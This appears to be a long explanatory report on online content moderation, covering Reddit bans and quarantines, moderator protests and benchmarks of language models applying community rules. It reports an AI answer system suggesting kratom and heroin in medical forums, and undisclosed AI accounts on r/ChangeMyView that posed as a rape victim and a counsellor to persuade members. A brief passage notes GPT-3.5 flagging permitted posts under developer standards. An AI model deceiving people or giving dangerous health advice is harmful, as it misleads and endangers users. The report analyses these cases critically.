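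Trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases where moderators had given a reason, but only 5% of undisputed ones. Disputes were also relatively common over hate speech, harassment and brigading, where a moderator may have to guess what someone meant. Rules about formatting and links caused few disputes because it is easy to check, for example, whether a title is too long.

### Language models on disputed comments

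Alipour and colleagues then tested whether language models could reproduce the moderators' final decisions. They took 1,000 cases from each of the 24 subreddits, half of them disputed, with equal numbers of removals and approvals in each half. They gave six models each comment along with the subreddit's name, description and rules, and used each model to classify the comment as one to approve or remove.

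The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for removals and approvals. Random guessing would score 0.5 at best.

| Model | Undisputed, people only | Disputed, bot involved | Disputed, people only | Undisputed, bot involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
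| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

No model did meaningfully better than guessing on disputes between people. The models did almost as well on disputes involving a bot as on undisputed human decisions, presumably because a word filter's mistakes are often easy to see. But they weren't good at the undisputed cases either, where the top score was 0.61, which suggests that something other than disagreement limited their performance.

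Missing context is a likely cause, since the models saw each comment without the conversation around it. In the full logs, almost 40% of comments were there because moderators had reviewed an entire thread, which may not be clear from a comment's text. Bots can also remove comments for reasons outside the text, such as the age of the author's account. The researchers tried to exclude these cases but may have missed some.

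To measure how difficult the comments themselves were, the researchers trained another model, RoBERTa-large, to predict the final decision from the text. They compared the probability it gave to the correct decision with the probability one would give without reading the comment:

difficulty score = log₂(probability after reading) − log₂(probability before reading)

Suppose moderators remove half of all comments, and the model, after reading one they removed, puts the chance of removal at 80%. The score is log₂(0.8) − log₂(0.5), or about 0.68, so the text helped the model predict the decision. If the model had put the chance at 10%, the score would be about −2.3, because the text misled it. Disputes between people had lower scores than undisputed human decisions across almost the whole range.

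The researchers conclude from this that disputed cases are inherently harder and that trying to improve the models is unpromising. This seems too strong. Their measure shows that one fairly small model got little useful information from the text of the comment. A better model that could also process the thread and the commenter's earlier comments might get much more. The six language models date from 2025 or earlier, and several were small even then, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models could do.

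### A ceiling on agreement

Moderators disagree with one another, so even a perfect model couldn't always match their decisions. If researchers score a system against whichever moderator handled each comment, the best it can do is predict what most of the team would decide. It will be marked wrong whenever the comment went to a moderator who disagreed with the majority.

The r/ChangeMyView audit gives a rough estimate of this ceiling. Two moderators disagreed on 14% of comments. If that disagreement were spread evenly, about 8% of the team would dissent on any given comment, and a perfect system would match the recorded decision 92% of the time. If it came only from comments that split the team in half, those would make up 28% of all comments. The system would match the recorded decision on half of those and on all the rest, or 86% overall. The same calculation using the 26% gap between the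 moderators' later judgements and the original outcomes gives a ceiling of between 74% and 85%.

These figures come from a small sample with many hard cases, so moderators should agree more often on everyday comments. On the comments that most need judgement, though, a system that agrees with moderators 85% of the time may be doing so about as often as they agree with each other.

A system could exceed this ceiling by predicting how each moderator would decide, but it would then copy their inconsistencies. *Venire* uses such predictions to find comments on which the team is likely to split, and recommends that several moderators vote on them. In a simulation with ratings of toxic comments, sending a third of cases to a panel made decisions almost as consistent as sending all of them. When paid volunteers applied r/ChangeMyView's rule against rudeness, a similar result required sending 60%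 of cases to a panel.

Language models can also read the same rule differently, so having them make the decisions wouldn't settle what a rule means. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested several models on the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network. The models usually agreed with one another, but agreed least on posts that had been moderated. When two models reached different decisions, they also tended to cite different parts of the policy.

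Moderators' decisions may also differ from what members want. Koshy and colleagues surveyed 798 users of r/ChangeMyView and found that four of its five rules each had the support of more than 70% of respondents. But users' opinions of reported comments matched the moderators' actions only loosely, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.45 depending on the rule, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

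Users were also poor at predicting what moderators would do. They expected moderators to remove 39% of the comments reported for failing to challenge the original poster's view, but moderators removed 80%. When shown the written rules and asked which ones applied, users found violations at rates closer to the moderators' removal rates, but they were not clearly better at identifying which comments moderators had removed.

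## Cases where a platform and its communities clashed

Rule pages and removal records mostly describe ordinary moderation. They contain little about what happens when a whole community rejects the platform's standards, or when the company overrules volunteers who object. The best evidence on these situations comes from a few conflicts that became public. People wrote about them because they were large or alarming, while disputes that moderators and administrators settle privately stay unknown to outsiders. The public cases can therefore show how a failure happens, but not how often.

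### The bans of 2015

In June 2015, a month after announcing its anti-harassment policy, Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, a forum with more than 150,000 subscribers that posted pictures of overweight people for ridicule. In August it banned r/CoonTown, a racist forum with more than 20,000 subscribers. Both communities had rules of their own. r/fatpeoplehate prohibited sympathy for fat people, so enforcing its rules more strictly would have made the forum worse.

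*You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) tested whether banning r/fatpeoplehate and r/CoonTown reduced hate speech on Reddit or only moved it around the site. Software picked out the 100 words most distinctive of each forum. The researchers then read examples of each word in use and kept only the words that people mostly used hatefully, which left 18 for r/fatpeoplehate and 23 for r/CoonTown.

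The researchers matched each of 22,211 r/fatpeoplehate users and 3,347 r/CoonTown users with someone who hadn't posted in the banned forum but used other subreddits popular with its members. Each pair had similar account ages, comment scores and numbers of posts. The researchers then compared the gap in hate-word use between the groups before and after the ban. If hate speech had been falling everywhere on Reddit, both groups would have used less of it and the gap would have stayed about the same.

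Before the ban, r/CoonTown users wrote about 40 more of the listed words per 10,000 than the users they were matched with. Afterwards the gap was about 8 words, a fall of 81%. For r/fatpeoplehate, the gap fell by 91%. With the full lists of 100 words, the gaps fell by 59% and 82%, so the paper's headline figure of "at least 80%" holds only for the shorter lists.

Among r/fatpeoplehate users, 21% stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of matched users. The difference was smaller for r/CoonTown, where 19% stopped posting, compared with 16% of matched users, but 21% of r/CoonTown users deleted their accounts, compared with 13% of matched users.

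The researchers also found 1,201 subreddits where former r/fatpeoplehate users had at least doubled their posting, and 275 where former r/CoonTown users had. Neither the newcomers nor the existing members used significantly more hate words in either set of subreddits. Some of the r/fatpeoplehate users went to r/RoastMe, where people volunteer to be insulted.

The simplest explanation is that many of these users already wrote differently elsewhere, much as people who use both r/RoastMe and r/ToastMe do, and the ban closed the place where they wrote hatefully. Chandrasekharan and colleagues suggest that norms and moderators in the other subreddits may also have restrained them. If so, the sitewide ban worked partly because other communities were already enforcing better standards. Reddit also kept banning copies of the two forums before they could grow.

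The results have several weaknesses. The word lists came from the banned forums, so they would miss insults that use ordinary words and new slurs. If the most hateful members left, the average use of hate words would fall even if nobody changed how they wrote. Some users may also have come back under new names.

Others went to Voat, a rival site that hosted successors to both forums. The researchers found 1,536 usernames from r/fatpeoplehate there. They concluded that the ban worked for Reddit but probably didn't make the internet less hateful.

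### Quarantines

Some former r/CoonTown users moved to r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and more than doubled their posting there. Reddit quarantined r/The_Donald in June 2019, nine months after quarantining r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist forum. Users could still take part in both after clicking through a warning screen, but the forums' posts no longer appeared in search results, recommendations or Reddit's page of popular posts.

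Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) studied both cases in *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit*. They projected each forum's trend from the 180 days before its quarantine and compared the projection with what happened in the next 180 days. They did the same for 100 other subreddits popular with each forum's users, to check for changes across Reddit.

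| Change after the quarantine | r/TheRedPill | r/The_Donald |
|---|---|---|
| New users posting | −80% | −58% |
| Total posts | −52% | +4% |
| Misogynistic words (r/TheRedPill) or racist words (r/The_Donald) | No significant change | No significant change |

The small rise in posts on r/The_Donald was within the normal range for the comparison subreddits. The drops in new users were much larger than typical, so the publicity doesn't seem to have attracted more people than the quarantine kept out.

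However, these percentages probably overstate the effect. The number of new users also fell in the comparison subreddits, by an average of 32% in one set and 41% in the other. If the quarantined subreddits would have declined that much anyway, the quarantines reduced new users by roughly 65–70% on r/TheRedPill and 29–39% on r/The_Donald. The researchers think the quarantines may have caused some of the decline in the comparison subreddits, because they shared users with the quarantined ones. If so, this adjustment is too large.

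The quarantine of r/TheRedPill also failed to make its posts less misogynistic. Administrators had told the forum's moderators that it would have to show a sustained reduction in misogyny to get out of quarantine. The number of posts fell by half, but the share of misogynistic language in them didn't change. Quarantine apparently hadn't persuaded the members who remained, and the researchers warn that isolation could make such groups more extreme.

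Word counts are also a narrow measure of a community's behaviour, so *Make Reddit Great Again* (2022), a later study of r/The_Donald, also examined the quality of the news articles members shared. It warns that an intervention can have good effects inside a community and bad ones elsewhere on the platform.

Chandrasekharan and colleagues observed that Reddit eventually banned most quarantined subreddits, though a few returned to normal. In November 2019, a moderator of r/The_Donald prepared for a ban by asking members to bookmark an outside website. Reddit banned the forum seven months later.

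### The hate rule that moderators asked for

Reddit had no explicit sitewide rule against hate speech for its first fifteen years. Its 2015 rules covered harassment and incitement to violence, and its chief executive, Steve Huffman, told users that racism itself was not against the rules. *Scope Creep*, a Future of Free Speech report on platforms' hate speech policies, describes how that changed.

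Many communities were already stricter than Reddit itself, and a norm against racist and homophobic abuse was common across Reddit well before 2020. But moderators could enforce it only in their own subreddits. They had no power over a forum devoted to such abuse, even if its members came into their communities.

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, more than 600 Reddit communities signed an open letter asking for a sitewide policy against racism, slurs and hate speech. Reddit introduced one on 29 June. According to the text quoted by The Swaddle, Reddit would ban communities and users that "promote hate based on identity or vulnerability".

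The first version of the rule also denied protection to groups "who are in the majority". Users pointed out that this could exclude women, and Reddit removed the wording by 1 July. The mistake applied to every community on the site, whereas the same mistake in a subreddit's own rules would have affected only its members.

Reddit banned about 2,000 communities when it announced the rule. They included r/The_Donald, the left-wing forum r/ChapoTrapHouse, and r/GenderCritical, a radical feminist forum that critics considered hateful to transgender people because of its views on sex and gender. Reddit said only about 200 of the banned communities had more than ten daily users.

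Reddit banned 6,915 communities for hate in 2020, 467 in 2021 and 749 in 2022. The number of individual items it removed for hate rose from 7,048 in 2020 to 79,316 in 2022. The Future of Free Speech suggests that the first bans eliminated most of the hateful communities and that Reddit got better at finding individual violations. These counts aren't enough to tell whether hate became more or less common, because they also depend on how hard Reddit looked for it.

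Reddit now relies heavily on software to enforce this rule. In July 2026, it said its systems were checking all English text for hate and violence and acting on violations within an average of five seconds of detecting them, and that wrongful removals had fallen by more than 40% (company announcements collected in Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes*, 2026). But it gave no figures for individual communities, so it is unclear how often the software mistakes a consensual insult on r/RoastMe for abuse.

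### Discord's removal of the WallStreetBets server

On 27 January 2021, Discord removed the server of r/WallStreetBets, a community of amateur traders who were helping to drive up the share price of the video game retailer GameStop. Discord said that the server had kept allowing hate speech and glorification of violence after repeated warnings, and that the decision had nothing to do with the trading.

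The community's moderators replied that they had used a bot to block offensive words, but that people had got around it with unusual characters. They also argued that someone in a gathering of 250,000 people will always say something that makes the group look bad.

If that account is right, the moderators had lost control of a server that was growing extremely fast, unlike those at r/fatpeoplehate, who were promoting hate. Removing the server punished every member for what some had posted. Members soon opened a new one, and Discord said the group was welcome as long as it improved its moderation. Discord might have achieved the same thing by helping with moderation before the ban, although it says its warnings were ignored.

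### Moderators closing their communities in protest

Reddit's volunteer moderators have sometimes used their control over communities against the company. On 2 July 2015, Reddit dismissed Victoria Taylor, its director of communications, without telling the moderators of r/IAmA, who relied on her to run one of the site's most popular forums. Moderators shut 2,278 subreddits in protest, according to *You Can’t Stay Here*.

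A larger protest followed in June 2023, when Reddit raised the price of access to its API, the interface that outside apps and bots use to read and post on the site. Christian Selig, who made the popular app Apollo, estimated the new prices would cost him about $20 million a year. Many moderators used such apps for their work. Moderators made thousands of communities private or read-only, according to Tech.co's *Reddit Moderators Rebel Against a New Anti-Protest Policy*.

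Reddit kept the new prices and warned that it could replace moderators who refused to reopen their communities. Some moderators then marked their subreddits "not safe for work", which reduced the company's advertising revenue. Reddit removed some of those moderators.

In 2024 Reddit began requiring moderators to get permission before making a community private or marking it "not safe for work". There was a reasonable case for this, because closing a community in protest locks out every member, including those who disagree with the protest or know nothing about it, and hides years of posts that others may need. But closing a community was the strongest form of pressure moderators had, and Reddit can now refuse to let them close a large one, though they can still resign or do less work.

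The dispute over outside tools has continued. Reddit stopped accepting new requests for public API access at the end of October 2026 and plans to end the remaining access in March 2027. It is moving bots to its own developer platform, a change it says will reduce scraping and automated abuse. A bot that nobody moves could stop working. According to Releasebot's copy of the announcement, Reddit asks moderators to contact it if they don't know who maintains a bot their community relies on.

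### Reddit Answers in medical communities

In October 2025, Reddit's AI system, Reddit Answers, gave dangerous medical advice alongside posts in r/FamilyMedicine. It answers questions using material from Reddit posts. The company had begun showing links to the system's answers under people's posts, including in communities whose moderators hadn't asked for them.

One answer from Reddit's AI, titled "Approaches to pain management without opioids", suggested kratom, a plant extract that US regulators warn can cause liver damage, seizures and addiction. The incident came to light when a user reported it in a moderation forum, according to 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin*.

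Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* (2025) quotes a healthcare worker's account of further tests. The first post the system cited on chronic pain urged readers to stop their prescribed medication and take high doses of kratom. When asked about medical uses of heroin, the system gave one answer that warned about addiction and another that linked to a post by someone who said heroin had saved their life. Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin* adds that the system mixed accurate and potentially dangerous advice about fever in newborns.

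The system took at least some of this advice from real posts instead of inventing it. A person's story about using heroin for pain might be acceptable in a forum where people discuss their own drug use, but when it appears under a question in a medical community, it can look like treatment advice the community endorses. A system that selects posts by subject alone will miss this difference.

Moderators couldn't switch off Reddit Answers or flag a bad answer in their own communities, though they could have deleted the same advice if a person had posted it as a comment. r/FamilyMedicine put a notice at the top of its page telling users to disregard any answers the system generated.

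Reddit then stopped showing related answers on sensitive topics beneath posts. Engadget asked which topics this covered but had received no reply when it published. Reddit also said the system already excluded material from private, quarantined and "not safe for work" communities. Under the 2024 rule, however, moderators need Reddit's permission to make a community private or label it "not safe for work" to keep its posts out of the system.

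It is unclear whether moderators can switch these features off now. The 2026 announcements that Releasebot collected describe several new uses of AI:

- a test of a search tab for AI answers
- AI-written descriptions of trending communities
- AI summaries of trending topics, also in testing
- a test in which product names in conversations link to AI summaries

None of these announcements mentions a way for moderators to turn the features off in their communities. Such a setting could still exist, but Reddit has announced community-level controls for other features. For example, before it opened video comments to all users in June 2026, it gave moderators a week to choose settings, including one that let only moderators post them.

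Reddit's AI search may also represent a community's knowledge poorly. An audit described in *Reddit AI Search Picks Already-Popular Comments, Audit Finds* (Southern, 2026) found that the search favoured formal, highly upvoted comments and less often chose ones about personal experience. That might keep out some dangerous anecdotes. But votes reflect the views of people who read a comment where it was posted, and their standards may be very different from those of the community where the answer appears.

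### Undisclosed AI accounts in r/ChangeMyView

Outsiders can also bring AI into a community against its rules. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-controlled accounts to argue with members of r/ChangeMyView. Only about 1% of English-language subreddits had any rule on AI at the time, but r/ChangeMyView prohibited bots and undisclosed AI content. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it ended, and the moderators told the members on 26 April 2025.

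The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some of which described invented personal experiences. One account posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, a second model inferred the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history so that the argument could be tailored to that person.

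Members of r/ChangeMyView award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind, so the researchers used deltas to measure persuasion. They reported in a draft paper that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones. Some of the AI comments relied on invented identities, so this result doesn't show how persuasive the same arguments would have been from accounts labeled as AI.

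The researchers acknowledged breaking the community's rule and apologized. They said that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had reviewed every comment for harm before posting it, and that the subject was important enough to justify the breach. The moderators objected that members had come to debate with people and had never agreed to be subjects in an experiment.

The researchers' argument for secrecy has some merit, because people who know they are talking to an AI may respond differently. But it doesn't explain why they had to use an unwilling community. They could have recruited volunteers who agreed in advance that some of their debate partners might be AIs.

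The community had a clear rule and active moderators, but the moderators couldn't enforce the rule against accounts they took for human. Reddit's administrators hadn't stopped the experiment either. After the disclosure, Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, while the moderators complained to the university.

The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university later issued a formal warning to the lead researcher and said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities in advance. The researchers decided not to publish their results.

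## Tests of language models given a community's written rules

The classifiers in the removal studies learned each community's standards from thousands of past decisions, and someone would have to retrain them whenever those standards changed. A language model can take the written rules as instructions instead. Researchers call this policy-as-prompt. It needs no training data, so even a small community could try it. Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023), in *Watch Your Language*, used a prompt along these lines:

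> You help moderate a subreddit about gardening. Here is its description, followed by its numbered rules. Read the comment below. Say whether you would remove it, which rules it breaks, how serious the violation is on a scale from 1 to 5, and why.

A program puts each new comment into this template, sends it to the model and acts on the answer by removing the comment or queuing it for a moderator to check. If the community decides to ban product recommendations, a moderator adds a sentence to the prompt, and the new rule applies from the next comment on.

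The drawback is that the prompt's wording has to convey the whole policy. When a company trains a classifier, annotators label thousands of examples, and the correct labels outweigh a few misreadings of the guidelines. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) points out that a prompt lacks this protection. To test how much the wording matters, the researchers, who work at Spotify, gave a content policy to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to sort playlist requests that moderators had labelled. They then rewrote the policy in several styles without meaning to change its content.

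A version with sections and bullet points gave the highest accuracy and a wordy version the lowest. Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, both scored about 79%, but the model classified some requests differently under each. A moderator who tidies a rule's text could therefore change which posts the tool flags, and the tool's overall accuracy might stay the same. Larger models may be less sensitive to such changes. Alipour and colleagues tried eleven prompts on four open models in their study of disputed moderation decisions, and the choice of prompt affected the larger models less.

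A model also has instructions besides the community's rules. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) describes those rules as one layer in a hierarchy of instructions, to be followed only where they fit with the layers above. The model can therefore set aside a rule that a moderator may think is firm.

### GPT-3.5 on 95 subreddits

Kumar and colleagues ran one of the first large tests of a language model given a community's written rules in its prompt. They used comments from 2016 and 2017 that Chandrasekharan and colleagues had collected, sampling 500 that moderators had removed and 500 that they had left up from each of 95 subreddits. Always answering "no violation" would therefore have matched the moderators' decisions 50% of the time. The model was OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

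In the median subreddit, accuracy was 64%, precision 83% and recall 40%. The model flagged few comments and was usually right about those, but it missed most of what moderators had removed. Results varied widely between communities. The table shows results for the best, a typical and the worst subreddit, and results when the researchers put Reddiquette, Reddit's code of manners, ahead of the community's own rules.

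| Subreddit | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Accuracy with Reddiquette added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/movies | 81% | 95% | 68% | 82% |
| r/IAmA | 64% | 84% | 37% | 64% |
| r/askscience | 38% | 87% | 11% | 39% |

The r/askscience figures can't all be right if the sample was balanced. If the model caught 55 of 500 removed comments and wrongly flagged about 8 of 500 kept ones, its accuracy would be 55%, not 38%. Either the sample contained far more removals than intended or one of the figures is wrong. Either way, the model did badly, missing about nine in ten removals. Applying that community's standards requires a model to judge the science as well as the tone.

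Adding Reddiquette made almost no difference to accuracy. Kumar and colleagues treat it as a set of platform rules, but it mostly covers good manners, which GPT-3.5 had presumably already learned about. The experiment covered only three subreddits, and it doesn't show whether a model would gain from reading Reddit's actual content policy.

In communities that allow what most others forbid, GPT-3.5 made the opposite mistake of flagging acceptable posts. These false alarms made up 68% of its errors in r/NSFW_GIF, a forum for pornographic images, compared with 13% across all subreddits. They often occurred because the model flagged the sexual content that people go there to post. This is what one would expect if the developer's standards sometimes override the community's.

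OpenAI's updates also changed the results. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 had a median recall of 63% and a median precision of 75%. With the same prompts and comments, the June version's median recall fell to 40% and its median precision rose to 83%. In the median subreddit, a filter set up in March would have gone from missing 37% of removals to missing 60% after the update, even with the same rules.

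Balanced samples also make moderation look easier than it is. In November and December 2023, the researchers collected new comments from the same subreddits and sampled them at each community's real removal rate, which averaged about 2%. They had enough data for 62 subreddits. Average accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, but labeling every comment as non-violating would have been about 98% accurate. Recall fell from 43% to 29% and precision from 83% to 6%, so moderators had left up about 15 of every 16 comments the model flagged.

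Some of those flags were probably correct. Two people reread the model's r/worldnews errors from the balanced test and sided with the model on 48% of its false alarms, including one over a plain insult that moderators had apparently missed. If that share held in the live test, about half of the flags would have been justified. Moderators might find that useful in a review queue, but few would let such a tool delete comments by itself.

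Kumar and colleagues thought missing context caused most of the errors. They took comments that the model had misjudged in the live test, added the comment each one was replying to, and asked the model again. This corrected 35% of the errors. However, they reran only the errors, so the experiment doesn't show how many correct decisions the extra context would have turned into errors. They also report that Google's Gemini Pro performed almost identically to GPT-3.5 on the three subreddits in the table. All twelve Gemini figures match the ones for GPT-3.5 with a prompt to think step by step, which may be a copying error.

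### A test on Mastodon

*Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media* reports a 2024 test of six small open models on 50,800 Mastodon posts. Each model read a server's rules and scored how well a post complied with them. Mastodon doesn't give researchers access to past moderation decisions, so they couldn't calculate accuracy and instead measured how much the models agreed with one another. The kappa was only 0.25.

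Thirty people with experience of Mastodon or community moderation then reviewed 30 posts. They rated the models' judgements highly, but each person rated only the answer they had already picked as the best of the six, so the ratings are weak evidence of how any one model would do alone. The models had trouble with vague rules, such as a lone instruction to "be good". They also gave slightly lower scores to posts with sensitive content, and the servers with the lowest average scores were mostly devoted to it. Without real moderation decisions for comparison, it is unclear whether those posts broke more rules or the models were too strict, as GPT-3.5 was in r/NSFW_GIF.

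### How PluRule was built

*PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, May 2026) is a much broader test. It contains 13,371 rule violations from 1,989 Reddit communities, covering 2,885 rules and nine languages. The model gets the community's full list of rules and has to choose the one that a comment breaks, or answer that it breaks none, which is harder than deciding whether to remove the comment.

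To build such a test, the researchers needed to know which rule each comment had broken, and a removal alone doesn't reveal that. They relied on moderators who had explained themselves in public:

1. They searched an archive of Reddit for comments in which a moderator replied to a user. After excluding bots, adult communities and communities with fewer than two rules, they had about 9 million replies from 17,468 subreddits.
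2. They downloaded each community's rules as they stood in November 2025. Software scored how similar each reply was in meaning to each rule. The researchers kept a reply if it closely matched one rule and discarded it if it came near to matching several.
3. They paired each violating comment with a compliant one, meaning a comment from the same discussion that had drawn no reply from a moderator. Where they had a choice, they preferred comments with low scores from voters, which made the pairs harder to tell apart.
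4. A language model, Qwen3-30B, checked whether the moderator's reply really said that the user had broken the matched rule. About 18% of the pairs failed this check, which left 13,371.

Three of the researchers then read 100 of the moderators' replies and decided which rule each one referred to. The automatic labels matched their conclusions in 96 cases, which is good evidence that the software usually found the rule the moderator meant. The researchers could read the moderator's explanation, which the models were not given, so this result does not show how well people would do at the models' task. It also does not confirm that the comments labelled compliant were compliant.

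One test case comes from r/santamonica, a forum about the Californian city. In December 2020, members were arguing about a lawsuit over the redevelopment of a hotel. One person wrote that hotels bring in customers and tax revenue. Another replied, "You must work for Dell", accused Dell of avoiding taxes on the hotel, and called him a "right wing a-hole".

The community has seven rules, so the model had eight possible answers. The correct answer was the rule against calling people paid shills because they disagree with you, which the comment broke by saying "You must work for Dell". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting other redditors, explaining that the insult in the comment was a personal attack. But that insult was aimed at Dell, and the rule protects members of the forum. The model based its answer on the rudest words and missed the accusation against the person the comment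 was replying to.

PluRule counts GPT-5.2's answer as wrong, but the comment did break a rule, so the answer would still have helped a moderator who was using the model only to find comments worth checking.

### What the models scored

The researchers tested the models on 2,834 pairs, with at least one from every community. They first showed each model the comment with the community's description and rules, then added more of the surrounding discussion. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-5.2 on its high reasoning setting and of the largest open model in the test, the standard version of Qwen3-VL-30B. The no-violation baseline is 50% because half of the comments are compliant.

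| What the model saw | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL-30B |
|---|---|---|
| The comment, description and rules | 55.0% | 50.2% |
| Plus the comments leading up to it | 56.2% | 51.0% |
| Plus the original post | 57.3% | 51.1% |
| Plus labels showing who wrote what | 57.7% | 52.4% |
| Plus images | 57.6% | 52.3% |

Context added less than three points in total for either model. That is surprising if missing context explains most errors, as Kumar and colleagues thought. Perhaps the models need a different kind of context, such as how the community's moderators usually apply a rule, which a single discussion can't supply. More reasoning didn't help much either. GPT-5.2 scored about the same on its low reasoning setting, and the Qwen models designed to reason at length did worse than the standard versions.

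Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of rule. With full context, GPT-5.2 scored 69% on pairs involving a civility rule, 66% on rules about language and 63% on self-promotion. It scored below the baseline on rules requiring evidence (47%), rules about relevance (44%) and rules against low-effort comments (43%). These figures include the compliant comment in each pair, so 69% is not the share of uncivil comments the model caught.

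Kachwala and colleagues suggest that the models do better on rules that many communities share. Rules on civility and self-promotion, the most widespread types in the data, fit this explanation. But across all types of rule, the correlation between how common a rule was and how well a model applied it was weak, and it was statistically significant for only one of the Qwen models. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern may be that an insult is usually visible in the comment itself, while judging whether a comment is low-effort or irrelevant requires knowing what the community expects.

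### What 57.6% means

GPT-5.2's overall score combines two quite different results. With full context, it named the right rule for 42.6% of violating comments and correctly cleared 72.7% of compliant ones. The test has equal numbers of each, so its accuracy is the average of the two:

(42.6% + 72.7%) ÷ 2 ≈ 57.6%

Kachwala and colleagues accurately describe this as only slightly better than a trivial baseline, which reaches 50% without identifying a single violation. But that description makes the model sound worse than it is. The communities the researchers started from had 7.5 rules on average, so choosing at random among all the options would be right roughly 12% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did far better than that.

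The researchers also calculated the score with violating comments counted twice as much as compliant ones. GPT-5.2 drops to 52.6% on this version, which they present as a worse result. However, the no-violation baseline drops to 33.3%, so the model's lead over it grows from about 8 points to 19.

The score also counts two kinds of mistake equally. For the 57.4% of violating comments that GPT-5.2 got wrong, it either named a different rule, as it did in r/santamonica, or said that no rule was broken. Its accuracy at separating violating from compliant comments was therefore between 57.6%, if it never named a different rule, and about 86%, if it always did and so noticed every violation.

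In a later paper, *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested Jev, a system that reads instructions like a language model but picks from a list of answers instead of writing text. They gave it Facebook's hate speech policy, divided into 41 categories. Jev flagged 98% of the violating sentences but chose the right category for only 28% of them. False alarms made up more than a quarter of all its decisions.

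Picking the wrong rule matters little if a moderator reads every flagged comment. But if the tool tells users why it removed their comments, a wrong reason will confuse them and give them grounds to appeal.

Another problem is that the moderators' replies date from before March 2023, while the rules date from November 2025. Leibmann and colleagues found that a community's rules stay unchanged for a little over a year on average, so most of these communities have probably revised their rules between those dates. If a community has dropped a rule, old violations of it mostly disappear from the test because they no longer match anything. But if a subreddit added a ban on political comments in 2024, a political comment from 2019 would count as compliant because no moderator had objected to it, and a model that correctly applied the current rules would be marked wrong. Kachwala and colleagues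 acknowledge that some of their matches may be anachronistic, but they don't estimate how many.

Even when the rules haven't changed, the lack of a moderator response is weak evidence that a comment was acceptable, because moderators miss most violations. PluRule also leans towards milder violations, because moderators often remove serious abuse without explaining why and the researchers left out comments whose text had been deleted. Models would probably score higher on threats and slurs than they did on this test.

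All these problems make GPT-5.2 look less capable than it was, but it still wasn't ready to moderate alone. Suppose 50 of 1,000 comments in a forum break a rule, which is close to the share that moderators remove on Reddit. At the rates measured in PluRule, the model would name the right rule for 21 of the 50 and wrongly flag 259 of the other 950. The real number of false alarms should be lower, because PluRule's compliant comments come from discussions where somebody else broke a rule, and most comments in a forum are easier to clear. But even at a fifth of that rate, the model would wrongly flag about 50 comments, more than twice the number of violations it labelled correctly.

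### Later scores on PluRule

Mazzoni and Failla published a comparison in October 2026 in which GPT-5.2 was still the newest general-purpose model. They added results for Jev and a similar system called Laya, using nearly all of PluRule's test pairs. Given only the comment and the community's rules, the systems compare as follows.

| System | Accuracy | Violations matched to the right rule | Compliant comments cleared |
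|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (May 2026) | 55.0% | 40.9% | 69.2% |
| Jev v1.13 (October 2026) | 48.4% | 35.3% | 61.4% |
| Laya v0.3 (October 2026) | 35.8% | 3.9% | 67.7% |
| No-violation baseline | 50.0% | 0% | 100% |

Jev's accuracy was slightly below the baseline even though it identified more than a third of the violations. Higher accuracy can also be misleading. When the researchers gave Jev examples of past moderation decisions instead of the rules, its accuracy reached 58.3%, slightly above GPT-5.2's best score, but it matched only 26.5% of violations to the right rule.

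Jev and Laya are specialized systems, so their results don't show how much general-purpose models have improved. Developers have released stronger general-purpose models since GPT-5.2, so its scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. In *Asking For It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2025) instead trained models for the same task on enforcement records from Reddit and Lemmy, a network of independently run forums.

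### Rules that affect one another

PluRule assumes that each comment breaks one rule at most, but in real policies one rule can change what another means. To judge a sexual post on Discord, for example, a moderator has to combine a sitewide prohibition, the age-restricted label that lifts it and any ban by the server's owner.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RuleSafe-VL*, tested this kind of reasoning in May 2026. They used the public policies of platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok on nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injury. Experts split the policies into 93 simple rules and labelled 92 relations between them, of four kinds:

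- **Gating:** one rule applies only if another condition is met. A policy might forbid violent footage when someone shares it to celebrate the violence.
- **Override:** an exception cancels a rule, for example by allowing the footage if someone shares it to condemn the violence.
- **Threshold:** one rule makes another stricter or more lenient, for example by allowing the footage behind a warning label.
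- **Independent:** both rules matter, but neither changes the other.

The researchers then assembled 2,166 image-text pairs. In 1,248 of these, the right decision depended on missing information, such as whether the audience included children or whether the purpose was medical. They tested ten models and compared them with two human experts, who worked on a smaller set. The scores below are macro-F1 out of 100, except in the last row, which gives the percentage of cases where the model reached the right decision under every version of the missing information.

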